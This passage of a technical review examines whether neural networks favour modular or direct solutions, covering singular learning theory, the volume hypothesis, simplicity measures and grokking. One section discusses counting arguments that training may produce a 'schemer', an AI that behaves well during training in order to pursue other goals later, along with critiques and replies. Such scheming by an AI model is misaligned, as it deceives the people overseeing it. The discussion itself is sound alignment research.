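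Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used λ to influence which of two algorithms a network learned. Their networks judged whether a string of parentheses was properly nested. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, so a network could fit the data by checking the nesting or by comparing the two totals. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affected λ for each algorithm, then added examples meant to raise λ for one of them. When they raised λ for nesting, all 100 retrained networks learned to compare totals, and average accuracy on the omitted strings fell from 0.310 to 0.004. An intervention in the other direction raised average accuracy to 0.497, although it unexpectedly lowered λ for both algorithms, most of all for nesting.

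These results fit the theory, but the added examples may also have affected training in ways unrelated to λ. The results also don't show whether modular solutions have low λ, because the two algorithms compute different functions rather than the same function in modular and direct ways. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the same free-energy comparison to grokking, in which a network fits its training data well before it generalizes to new data.

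### Why modular networks might have lower λ

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that harmless changes to the weights, or *free directions*, combine more freely when parts of a network interact weakly. By this argument, weaker interaction means lower λ, other things equal.

The simplest case is two unconnected modules side by side, each with its own inputs and outputs. Both the loss and λ are sums of two parts, one for each module.

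Suppose instead that one module passes m values to the other. This is closer to an intermediate computation, where g(x) has to reach the part that computes h. A change inside the first module is now guaranteed to be harmless only if it also keeps those m values fixed. Each value passed adds a constraint, which can remove free directions. This favours a narrow connection, because a module that passes on only the value "a = b" should have more internal freedom than one that passes on a dozen numbers.

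Weak connections count for less. If a value reaches the second module through a weight w, the paper estimates that the constraint removes a fraction

1 − 2 (log w / log ε)

of the free directions that a weight of 1 would remove. At a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁴, a weight of 0.1 removes half as many, and a weight of 0.01 removes none. The paper therefore proposes looking for modules by dividing a network into parts so that the sum of the logarithms of the connection strengths between them is as small as possible.

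This argument is heuristic, and the paper acknowledges its gaps. It counts only the free directions inside the modules and holds the connections between them fixed. Changing the connections might add free directions, but the argument doesn't estimate how many. It also assumes that a modular solution with low loss exists. It compares networks whose parts have the same internal freedom but interact more or less strongly, whereas a direct solution might have no corresponding parts. The paper grants that non-modular solutions may be far more numerous and that the one with the lowest λ may be non-modular, though it finds no compelling reason to expect this.

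### Does low λ pick out the right solutions?

Skalse (2023) made a more basic objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. The theory covers a very wide range of models, so it cannot by itself tell us which functions will have low λ. That depends on the parameter-function map. Skalse illustrated the point with a model that has 15 parameters and computes a polynomial:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

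The constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit the single data point (1, 1). Skalse argued that x⁴ would have the lower λ, because higher powers use more parameters that can trade off against each other, and that the model would therefore be more likely to learn the more complicated function.

The arithmetic doesn't support this for this polynomial. If there are enough data to identify the function, each of the five coefficients must match its target value, and each adds ½ to λ, however many parameters it multiplies together. Both functions therefore have λ = 5/2, and multiplicity breaks the tie. A product that must be zero gains extra room where several of its factors are small at once, which makes the multiplicity 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, so the constant has more room.

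The general point holds even though the example is faulty. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, agreed in the discussion below the post that some models give complicated functions a lower λ than simple ones. He also agreed that the theory doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular do well on new data. Skalse thought that low λ probably goes with simplicity in neural networks, but that this link has to come from facts about the networks. Likewise, we can't use a theorem that favours low λ to draw conclusions about modules until someone shows that networks with modules have low λ.

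In another reply, Jesse Hoogland, who also works on the theory, argued that the polynomial is a poor guide because its parameters have the same symmetries everywhere. In a neural network, some freedom appears only at particular solutions. For example, the graph of a ReLU network with one input is a line with kinks in it. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the kink between them has no effect and can slide along until it meets the next one. A network that computes a function with fewer kinks than it has neurons therefore has freedom that a more complicated function would use up.

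Murfet also corrected a common reading of λ, explaining that λ describes how quickly volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens, while a region's overall size affects only the constant in the free energy. This matters for the conflict with Do and colleagues because the number of ways to arrange a solution within a network also affects the constant. With enough data, any difference in λ outweighs a fixed difference in the number of arrangements.

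But "enough data" may be an impractical amount. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that in the worst case the formula might become accurate only when the number of examples is exponential in the number of parameters. The formula also depends on exact degeneracy, but many weights in real networks have a very slight effect. For the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, the fourth power dominates at tolerances well above 10⁻⁴ and λ looks like ¼, while at much smaller tolerances λ is ½. The post describes a similar failure when a network learns to write a matrix as a product of two others. If the matrix has many small but non-zero components, treating them as zero gives the wrong free energy. So a comparison of modular and direct solutions should use λ at the tolerance training actually reaches, and the ranking could change with the tolerance.

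### Idle neurons against redundant copies

We can compare the two arguments by asking what happens to a neuron that a solution doesn't need. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes an "embedding principle", by which the loss landscape of a wide network contains the critical points (where the loss is locally level) of every narrower one. A narrow solution can fit inside a wide network in several ways, since the extra neurons can sit idle or share the work of neurons already in use.

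Suppose a ReLU neuron has *a* incoming weights, including its constant, and *b* outgoing weights. In the table, each role's addition to λ is half the number of conditions that role imposes. This rough count ignores points where the different cases meet.

| Role of the neuron | Conditions | Added to λ | If a = b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off for every training input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active, but with outgoing weights of zero | b | b/2 | 5 |
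| Copy of a neuron already in use | a − 1 | (a − 1)/2 | 4.5 |
| Does a job of its own | a + b − 1 | (a + b − 1)/2 | 9.5 |

If a neuron is off for every training input, all its weights can change slightly without affecting the network's output. A neuron that copies another must respond to the same pattern, so its incoming weights are fixed except for their overall scale. Its outgoing weights can take any value, because the original's outgoing weights can compensate.

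Do and colleagues' proof gives a solution with redundant copies at least as much volume as one with idle neurons, then multiplies by the number of places the copies could go. But with ten incoming weights and a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the table implies that a copy shrinks the volume by a factor of about 10¹⁸, while the choice of position in a layer of 100 neurons increases it by a factor of only about 100. Solutions with copies would then be rare, and the decline in ρ with width would mostly disappear.

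That conclusion depends on how easily a neuron can be off for every input. If only one weight setting in 10¹⁷ does this, copies come out ahead again. Some smooth alternatives to ReLU never switch off completely, so an idle neuron needs outgoing weights of zero. The table then gives 5 for the idle neuron and 4.5 for the copy. With values that close, the number of arrangements matters, and wide networks could be full of copies, as Do and colleagues predict. Their pruning results fit this prediction, since deleting near-duplicate neurons revealed cleaner structure.

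A network full of copies can still perform the intermediate computation, though, so it isn't necessarily a direct solution. For example, it may compute "a = b" in five places and use all five. It lacks a module because changing one copy would leave the other four unchanged.

The last row of the table matters most for the choice between direct and modular solutions, because it gives the penalty for each neuron a solution needs. At 9.5 per neuron and a million examples, that penalty is about 131 nats. The repaired bound of Do and colleagues, taken at face value for three primitives, two layers and a width of 96, is about 14 nats, so the penalty for a single extra working neuron would be about nine times as large.

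The toy equality task shows how hard it is to guess which solution needs fewer. Both networks had eight hidden neurons, but the direct one can manage with five. Since |z| = 2 ReLU(z) − z, each of its four absolute values needs only one neuron, and a fifth can supply all the leftover linear terms. Its score becomes

6 ReLU(u) + 6 ReLU(v) − 4 ReLU(u + v) − 4 ReLU(u − v) + ReLU(u − 3v + 12) − 11½,

which agrees with the original on all 256 inputs. In a network with three hidden layers, it would need one more neuron in each later layer to carry the score forward, for a total of seven. The modular network uses eight. On this rough count the direct solution has slightly more room, even though the modular one has the tidier structure.

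## Does the larger region of weight space win?

Comparing volumes helps predict the result of training only if training tends to end in the largest region of weight space. According to the *volume hypothesis*, it does, and weight settings that fit the training data and also work on new data fill far more volume than those that fit only the training data. Almost any procedure that fits the training data should therefore find settings that also work on new data. Researchers test this by comparing trained networks with random networks that happen to fit the same data.

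### Random weights favour simple functions

The first evidence came from untrained networks. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can compute almost all of them. If random weights were equally likely to produce each of these functions, the same one would almost never come up twice.

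In samples of up to ten billion weight settings, some functions appeared repeatedly. On the curve that fits their frequencies, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1% and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. A sample of that size can show only about the first ten of those orders. All the frequent functions were simple, meaning that a standard compression algorithm could greatly shorten their lists of outputs. To connect this with training, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent samples the settings with zero training error "close to uniformly".

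The preference for simple functions depends on the network's architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights and measured how sharply their outputs varied across a grid of inputs. ReLU networks almost always computed smooth, simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. In networks that used tanh or a sine wave instead, larger weights or extra layers made the functions much more complex. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered the complexity, while multiplying activations together, as the attention layers of language models do, raised it.

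Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward smooth functions over jagged ones. Gradient descent could train it, but the trained network was practically useless on new data. So random networks compute simple functions in popular designs, but not in all designs, and a task that needs a complicated function may suit a different design better.

### Random networks against trained ones

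The most direct test is *guess and check*, which draws random weights until some fit the training data. Chiang and colleagues found in 2023 that the resulting networks did about as well on new data as trained ones. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced that result to poor training. They fitted 2,000 networks to 16 images of handwritten 0s and 7s. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, trained networks got 83.6% of new images right and random ones 82.8%. Those starting weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as the network fitted the data, and gradient descent nearly stopped. With standard starting weights, the trained networks reached 96.3%. The random networks did not improve, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change which answer it gives.

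Guess and check works only for tiny datasets. A function chosen at random would fit 600 images from ten categories with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, avoided this problem with a method from physics. To make it feasible, they restricted each weight to +1 or −1. Their program flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how common each combination of training and test accuracy is. It favours moves towards combinations that seem rare, so it reaches networks that random guessing would never find.

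The table shows test accuracy for the smallest of their three designs, which has about 76,000 weights.

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, trained | Clothing, random | Clothing, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

With more data, the accuracy gap between the random and trained networks narrows from 30 points to 13.5 on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate. That would explain why studies of tiny datasets gave evidence against the volume hypothesis while a study of larger ones supported it. The digits results are weaker support than they appear, because the gap has less room to persist as both kinds of network approach 100% accuracy.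 The random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, however, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

More data also changes which region is largest. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) examines why training on a small dataset never produces the better networks that training on a large one does, and suggests that other solutions take up more of the volume when the dataset is small.

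In some cases, guess and check provably fails. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that must reconstruct a table of numbers with a simple structure from a few measurements of it. The learner represents the table as a product of weight matrices. As the matrices get wider, guess and check gets worse, until it predicts the unmeasured part no better than a network that ignores the data. Each entry of the table is then a sum of so many small random contributions that one entry carries almost no information about another. Earlier work proved that gradient descent does well on this problem. Guess and check improves with depth and becomes perfect in the limit, at least for a version without non-linear functions. The result on width doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because it requires a non-linear function that treats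 positive and negative numbers symmetrically.

### Do both procedures find the same functions?

Two procedures can have similar accuracy and still make different mistakes. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, therefore compared the functions that the procedures produced. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 images to tell odd digits from even ones, and repeated the training a million times from different starting weights. They identified each trained network's function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions.

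For comparison, they drew a million functions using approximate Bayesian sampling, which amounts to picking at random among the weight settings that fit the data. The two procedures had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. A given function's probabilities under the two procedures usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for trained networks and 1.61% for randomly drawn ones. Other optimisers, network designs and datasets gave similar results.

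With 10³⁰ possible functions, the agreement looks more surprising than it is. Only about 167,000 of those functions make three mistakes or fewer on the test images, and accurate networks will mostly be among them. Mingard and colleagues also found that each image has its own chance of being misclassified, roughly independent of the others. Two procedures that tend to misclassify the same images will therefore produce mostly the same functions. The researchers also made their random draws using a formula that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, so they did not sample the weights of the network they trained.

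Still, this is good evidence that volume predicts much of what gradient descent does when data are plentiful. It fits the pattern in Pakman and colleagues' results, since 10,000 images is far more than their 600.

### Why a random fit can work on new data

Buzaglo and colleagues proved that a large random network will probably do well if a much narrower "teacher" network could have produced the labels. Let p be the probability that random weights compute exactly the same function as the teacher. If the number of training examples N is larger than

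(−log p + 3 log(2/δ)) ÷ ε,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, a random network that fits the examples will be wrong on less than a share ε of new inputs. The proof has three main steps:

1. Guess and check needs about 1/p draws to hit a network that matches the teacher, and such a network fits any training set. So the procedure in effect chooses from a list of about 1/p networks.
2. A network that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs passes N random examples with a probability below e^(−εN).
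3. The expected number of bad networks on the list that pass is therefore below e^(−εN)/p, which becomes small once N is well above −log(p)/ε.

In the earlier example of a network with 100 hidden units, matching the teacher fixes 120 of the 1,100 weights. If each weight has 16 possible values, p is at least 16⁻¹²⁰, and about 7,000 examples are enough for 95% accuracy with 99% confidence. The standard bound, which counts all 1,100 weights, would require about 61,000.

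The number of examples needed still grows with width, because the proof sets an outgoing weight to zero for every spare neuron. With 100,000 hidden units, the same guarantee would need more than 5 million examples. The theorem is therefore compatible with Alexander and colleagues' result, in which the network widens while the amount of data stays fixed. Giving each neuron its own scale factor slows this growth, because setting that one number to zero switches the neuron off. If the network has two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and the teacher has 10 in each, this cuts the number of fixed values between the layers from 10,010 to 2,100.

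For deep networks, this proof needs weights that come from a finite list of values. If weights can vary continuously, a random draw has no chance of hitting exactly zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the result to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. They let each copied weight vary within a small interval, and they give each spare neuron a strongly negative constant so that ReLU always turns its output to zero. The weights leading out of the spare neurons can then take any value. For a teacher of width w and depth d inside a network of width W and depth D, the error after n examples is at most about

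wdWD ÷ n,

ignoring logarithms. Bounds based on the size of the full network would grow with its roughly W²D weights instead.

Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong training labels. With m of them, the bound becomes W(wD + m)d/n. If the wrong labels are a fixed share of the data, the bound levels off at about W times that share as examples are added. For a network of width 100, even 1% wrong labels makes the guarantee empty. They also concede that random fitting is not a practical training method.

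If the narrow teacher is a modular network, the theorems guarantee that a large random network will compute the right function, but not that it will contain the teacher's modules. The probability p includes every weight setting that computes the function, including direct solutions, and the copies of the teacher only set a lower bound on it. Similarly, Madhow and Wang's proof for noisy labels constructs a component that memorises the wrong labels, but they don't expect a random network to contain one.

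### A larger region with the wrong answer

If each item in the hierarchical equality task can only be 0 or 1, the task becomes *four-bit parity*, where the answer is TRUE when an even number of the four items are 1. In *Constraining Solution Space to Improve Generalization*, Bullinaria searched for solutions to four-bit parity by drawing a network's 25 weights at random. The network had one hidden layer of four units, the fewest that can solve the task. Bullinaria needed 11.8 billion draws to find 20 sets of weights that gave the right answer on 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and all 20 were wrong on the sixteenth.

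Only two functions agree with parity on those 15 inputs: parity itself, and a function that gives the opposite answer on the missing input. If both were equally likely, the chance of 20 searches in a row finding the wrong one would be about one in a million, so the wrong function must fill much more of weight space. Bullinaria's explanation is that each hidden unit draws a flat boundary through the space of inputs, and a random boundary tends to leave the missing input on the same side as its nearest neighbours. In parity, changing any one bit reverses the answer, so those neighbours all have the opposite answer.

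Bullinaria then forced each hidden unit to give all four inputs the same weight, which left 13 free weights. Finding 20 solutions now took 16.3 million draws, about 700 times fewer than before, and Bullinaria states that all 20 must be right on the missing input. With equal weights, the network's output depends only on how many inputs are 1, so it must give the missing input the same output as any other input with the same number of 1s. This argument doesn't cover 0000 or 1111, because no other input has the same number of 1s as either of them.

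Parity is an extreme case and is hard to learn by gradient descent. Fifteen examples are far too few for the narrow-teacher theorem's guarantee to apply. This network also has only one hidden layer, so it can't compare two pairs in one layer and then compare the results in the next. The search shows that the larger region can hold the wrong function, but not how a deeper network's weight space would split between direct and modular solutions.

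### Counting functions and measuring volume

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against counting arguments in general by pointing to the success of neural networks on new data. They were responding to the argument that training will probably produce a *schemer*, an AI system that behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. The reasoning is that many different goals could lead a system to scheme, while a system that is not scheming needs more specific ones.

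Belrose and Pope answered with a parody of the counting argument, in which a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and the number of functions that fit the examples has more than 430 million digits. The share of those functions that get even half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to calculate. By the counting argument, the network should fail on nearly every new sum, but networks do learn to add. Networks can also learn the bad functions, since other researchers had deliberately trained networks to fit their training data perfectly while doing no better than chance on new data.

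They blamed the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. As in Bertrand's paradox, the result depends on how we divide up the outcomes. The rule gives the right answer for a die if we take the outcomes to be its six faces, but if we take them to be all the angles at which the die could come to rest, the rule predicts that dice will usually balance on an edge or a corner.

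Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming they had criticised, replied that he preferred a looser version of the argument. Suppose we know only that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. We should give a substantial probability to his having chosen a Chinese one. If we then learn that he once played golf in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses, we can tell that he likes golf, but we have little reason to change our minds about the restaurant. In the same way, Carlsmith thought it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had tried training large networks. Their success shows that training favours some kinds of solution, but critics still have to say which kinds, and whether schemers are among them. He agreed that direct evidence about what training favours should quickly outweigh a count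 of possible solutions.

Distinguishing the number of functions from the volume of weight space each one occupies resolves part of this dispute. The parody counts each function once. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected that a simple function can have a huge number of implementations, since any amount of irrelevant text can be added to a short program for it. Belrose and Pope doubted that reasoning about programs carries over to neural networks. But the narrow-teacher theorem describes the same effect in weights, because a function that needs only a few neurons leaves the others free. In the seven-input network, each function has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if we count functions, but the most common one has a probability of about 1% if we measure volume.

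The parody therefore refutes arguments that count functions, but not arguments that compare volumes of weight space, which correctly predict that networks will often do well on new data. An argument that direct solutions are more common than modular ones avoids this objection only if it measures how much weight space each kind fills.

Belrose and Pope's objection to indifference still partly applies, because comparing volumes also assumes an even spread, over weights instead of functions. Bullinaria's search and the addition example don't settle whether training follows that spread. The comparisons of random and trained networks test this more directly, and they suggest that an even spread is a fair approximation with plenty of data but a poor one with very little.

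### One function, several implementations

All of these experiments measure only a network's outputs. Pakman and colleagues recorded accuracy, and Mingard and colleagues treated two networks as the same if they gave the same labels to 100 images. Such measures can't distinguish the modular and direct networks for the toy equality task, which give the same outputs on all 256 inputs. Even a perfect match between trained and random networks would therefore not show that the volumes of these two implementations determine which one training produces.

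In the evolution model of Friedlander and colleagues, two numbers must add up to 1. Additive and multiplicative mutations both solve the problem, so a test of outputs would find no difference, but only multiplicative mutations favour solutions where one number is close to 1 and the other is close to 0. Similarly, gradient descent could find each function about as often as its volume in weight space predicts and still favour an unusual part of the region that computes it.

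Testing this would require random and trained networks that compute the same function. Researchers could run the same interchange interventions on both groups and compare how many networks in each use the intermediate result. They could in principle adapt the method of Pakman and colleagues by tracking interchange intervention accuracy alongside training and test accuracy. The longest run in that work took 645 hours, but sampling networks as small as those in the toy equality task would take much less time.

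## Which kind of solution is simpler?

Networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, and many researchers expect training to favour simple solutions too. Whether that would help modular solutions depends on the measure of simplicity. *Description length* is the number of bits needed to specify a solution, and the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. *Circuit size* is the number of parts or connections. *Depth* is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. *Weight norm* here means the sum of the squared weights.

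These measures rank the solutions differently even on the toy equality task. The table compares the modular network with the original direct network, which has eight hidden neurons, and the trimmed version, which has five.

| | Modular | Direct, 8 neurons | Direct, 5 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden neurons | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Sum of squared weights | 20 | 76 | 413 |

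All three networks give scores at least ½ away from zero on every input, so their weights can be compared fairly. Rescaling the neurons lowers the total weights but doesn't change their order. Training biased towards small weights would favour the modular network, while a bias towards few steps or few neurons would favour a direct network. The direct network with the fewest neurons has by far the largest weights, mostly because it needs the constants 12 and 11½.

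### Storing answers or chaining facts

Description lengths are easiest to compare when the task is to remember facts. Suppose a network must learn 10 relations, such as "mother of", among 1,000 entities, and each relation links every entity to one other entity at random. Specifying one entity out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so a table for one relation takes about 10,000 bits.

A chained relation, such as "mother of the singer of", applies one relation to the result of another. The direct solution stores the final answer for every entity. The modular solution stores the answers for each of the two relations separately and uses the first answer to look up the second. With 10 relations, there are 100 possible chains. The table shows how many bits each solution needs, excluding the small circuit that passes the first answer to the second lookup.

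| Questions to answer | Direct | Chained, each fact stored once | Chained, facts stored at two depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chained relation | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| All 100 chained relations | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

The direct solution is half the size of the chained one for a single chain, but ten times as large for all 100 chains if the chained solution stores each fact once. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) gives the general formulas. With N entities and R relations, direct storage takes N × R² × log N bits and chaining takes N × R × log N, so chaining reduces storage by a factor of R.

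The last column reflects how transformers, the networks behind most language models, process their input. Information passes through the layers once, in order, so after finding the singer, the network can't reuse the layers that did the first lookup. If "mother of" comes first in some chains and second in others, the network needs one copy of that table in an early layer and another in a later one. Johnston and colleagues found that this two-copy figure best fitted the capacity of their trained transformers.

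A language model usually also has to answer questions about single facts, which requires storing the ten tables anyway. Each direct table for a chained relation adds to that storage. Chaining may also require second copies of some tables, but only for relations that come second in a chain, so there are never more extra copies than chained relations. Apart from the chaining circuit, chaining therefore never needs more storage than direct tables do. The two need equal storage if the only chained relation is "mother of the mother of", which requires either one direct table or one extra copy.

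Which kind of solution is simpler depends on how many chained questions the network must answer for each single fact. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) varied this ratio in its two-hop experiments.

A network can also be too small to store the direct solution. Earlier research estimated that transformers store up to about 2 bits per parameter, though Johnston and colleagues measured about 1.6 on single facts. At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 200,000 parameters can hold 400,000 bits, which is enough for two copies of every fact but not for a million bits of separate answers. Even when the direct solution doesn't fit, training may not find the smaller one. Some of Johnston and colleagues' smallest models filled their capacity with separate answers and never switched to chaining, although chaining would have worked better.

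### Gates, wires and neurons

Similar trade-offs appear when the task is to compute something. Utgoff, Stracuzzi and Cochran (2001), in *Many-Layered versus Few-Layered Learning*, give an example from logic with eight yes-or-no inputs:

((A or B) and (C or D)) or ((E or F) and (G or H)).

The circuit as written has three layers, 7 gates and 15 wires. Multiplying out the brackets gives a list of eight pairs to check, starting with "A and C" and "A and D". That version has only two layers, but it needs 9 gates and 25 wires.

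We can also multiply out the other way, which gives a two-layer circuit that checks four conditions, such as "A or B or E or F", and requires all of them to hold. This circuit has fewer gates than the layered circuit (5) but more wires (21), so which one is simpler depends on whether we count gates or wires. Wires are the closer match to a neural network's weights.

Utgoff and colleagues argue more broadly that removing layers can make the remaining ones exponentially wider. For example, checking whether an even number of 20 inputs are 1, a task called parity, takes more than 500,000 gates with two layers of "and" and "or" gates. Comparing the inputs in pairs, then comparing the results in the same way until one is left, takes 19 comparisons. This difference doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, because a neuron can add up all its inputs at once, so a single hidden layer of 20 neurons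 is enough.

Their main case study is closer to a real learning problem. In solitaire, a card can go on a column if its colour differs from the card below and its rank is one lower. It can go on a bank if the suits match and its rank is one higher. The network sees only two numbers from 0 to 51, one for each card. A layered design with six layers works out suit, colour and rank before applying either rule. A shallower design with three layers divides the grid of card pairs into regions and labels each one. These are the numbers of neurons each design needs if the column rule comes first:

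| | Six layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Column rule | 27 | 23 |
| Extra for the bank rule | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 33 | 37 |

The shallower design is smaller than the layered one for one rule but larger for two, because the layered network can reuse its neurons for suit and rank, while the shallower network's boundaries for columns are useless for banks. The layered network's advantage depends on learning the rules one after the other. A three-layer network designed for both at once needs only 31 neurons, fewer than the layered one.

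Theorems about *compositional sparsity* predict a much bigger gap. A function is compositionally sparse if it combines smaller functions that each take only a few inputs. According to *Position* (2025), approximating such a function of d inputs to within an error ε takes on the order of ε^(−d) parameters in a network with one hidden layer, but on the order of d × ε^(−2) in a deep network that follows the function's structure.

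Suppose the function combines its eight inputs two at a time in a binary tree, and the tolerated error is 0.1. The shallow network then needs on the order of 10⁸ units. The tree has seven nodes, each a function of two inputs that takes about 0.1^(−2) = 100 units, so the deep network needs about 700. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) counts the deep network's units this way. Both figures ignore constant factors. The deep network doesn't have to match the tree exactly, as long as it contains the tree.

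The figure of 10⁸ is for the hardest functions, and the shallow network in the theorem gets no benefit from the function's structure. A particular function may need far fewer units. The same formula gives 10,000 units for a shallow network with four inputs, but a direct network solves the four-input toy equality task with five neurons. So the theorems show that direct solutions to some stepwise tasks must be enormous, but not whether a given task is one of them.

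### Small weights and short programs

Engineers often train networks with *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but they rarely train them to minimise bits or gates. A link between small weights and short programs would therefore matter in practice.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved such a link for *looped* networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, when every weight is a multiple of a fixed step size. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program for a function, the smallest weight norm of a network that computes it is close to K/log₂K when K is large, measured in units of the smallest non-zero weight. The logarithm appears because a non-zero weight's position in the network also carries information, and specifying that position among the many possible ones takes about log₂K bits.

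In the storage example, a program that chains facts needs about 100,000 bits. For a program of that length, Musat's formula gives a minimum norm equivalent to about 6,000 weights of the smallest size. A network that stored all 100,000 chained answers separately would need at least one non-zero weight for each, so its norm would be well above the minimum. A looped network can also run the same lookup twice, so it doesn't need a second copy of the facts.

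But Musat's theorem describes only the best possible network, and training may stop well short of it. Musat also found that drawing weights at random does not reproduce the preference for short programs. In very large looped networks, random draws either almost never have a small norm or almost never produce any output. Preferring small weights is therefore different from preferring large volume, and evidence for one doesn't establish the other.

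Most networks in use are not looped. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studied networks with residual connections. Jacot's measure adds up the sizes of the weights, counting a weight more heavily the more it affects the output. For functions that are hard enough to approximate, minimising this measure finds a circuit no larger than roughly the square of the smallest possible one. If the smallest circuit is modular and has 1,000 parts, this bound would still allow a direct circuit with about a million.

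Jacot also notes that circuit size and description length diverge on tasks where a short program has to run for a long time. Repeating a step a thousand times barely lengthens a program, but a circuit without loops needs a thousand copies of that step.

### A rule that replaces a table

The clearest example of training favoring a compact solution is grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) reported in small networks trained on arithmetic. The networks got every training example right long before they did better than chance on new examples. The delay was longer when the training set was smaller.

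Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer, with weight decay, on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. The training set was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network fitted these pairs quickly, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it rose to nearly 100%.

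By then the network was doing addition with angles:

1. It turns each number into a position on a circle, using the sine and cosine of wa and wb, where w is a whole multiple of 2π/113.
2. It combines these into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using the standard trigonometric identities. Going past 113 is the same as going once around the circle, so the remainder takes care of itself.
3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.
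4. It adds up the scores from five different values of w. The five waves all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, which reduced its performance to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance. The network therefore computes the position of a + b on the circle as an intermediate step.

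The network changed more gradually than its accuracy on new pairs did. Nanda and colleagues distinguish three phases. The network first memorises the training pairs, then gradually builds the trigonometric rule while keeping the memorised answers, and finally loses those answers as weight decay shrinks them. Accuracy on new pairs jumps only in the last phase, after the rule is in place.

Multiplication works in a similar way. Earlier analyses had found no sparse set of frequencies in networks trained to multiply, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that those analyses had looked along the wrong axes. When the modulus is prime, every non-zero number is a power of some fixed base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, modulo 7 with base 3, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The network converts multiplication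 into addition and then uses the circle.

### Why the rule wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the change by comparing how much weight each solution needs. Even when every training answer is right, the network can lower its loss by giving the correct answers higher scores. Higher scores require larger weights, but weight decay shrinks the weights. Varma and colleagues call a solution *efficient* if it produces high scores from a small weight norm. Training gradually moves weight from the less efficient solution to the more efficient one. Grokking happens when the efficient solution is also slower to learn.

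A table grows with every training example. Each answer modulo 113 takes about 6.8 bits, so memorising 30% of the pairs takes about 26,000 bits and memorising all of them takes about 87,000. The trigonometric rule stays the same size however many examples there are. There should therefore be a *critical dataset size* above which the rule becomes more efficient than the table.

Varma and colleagues first measured how large the weights had to be for memorising and for using the rule separately. They trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and found that larger datasets required larger weights to reach the same scores. In networks that used the rule, dataset size did not affect the size of the weights needed.

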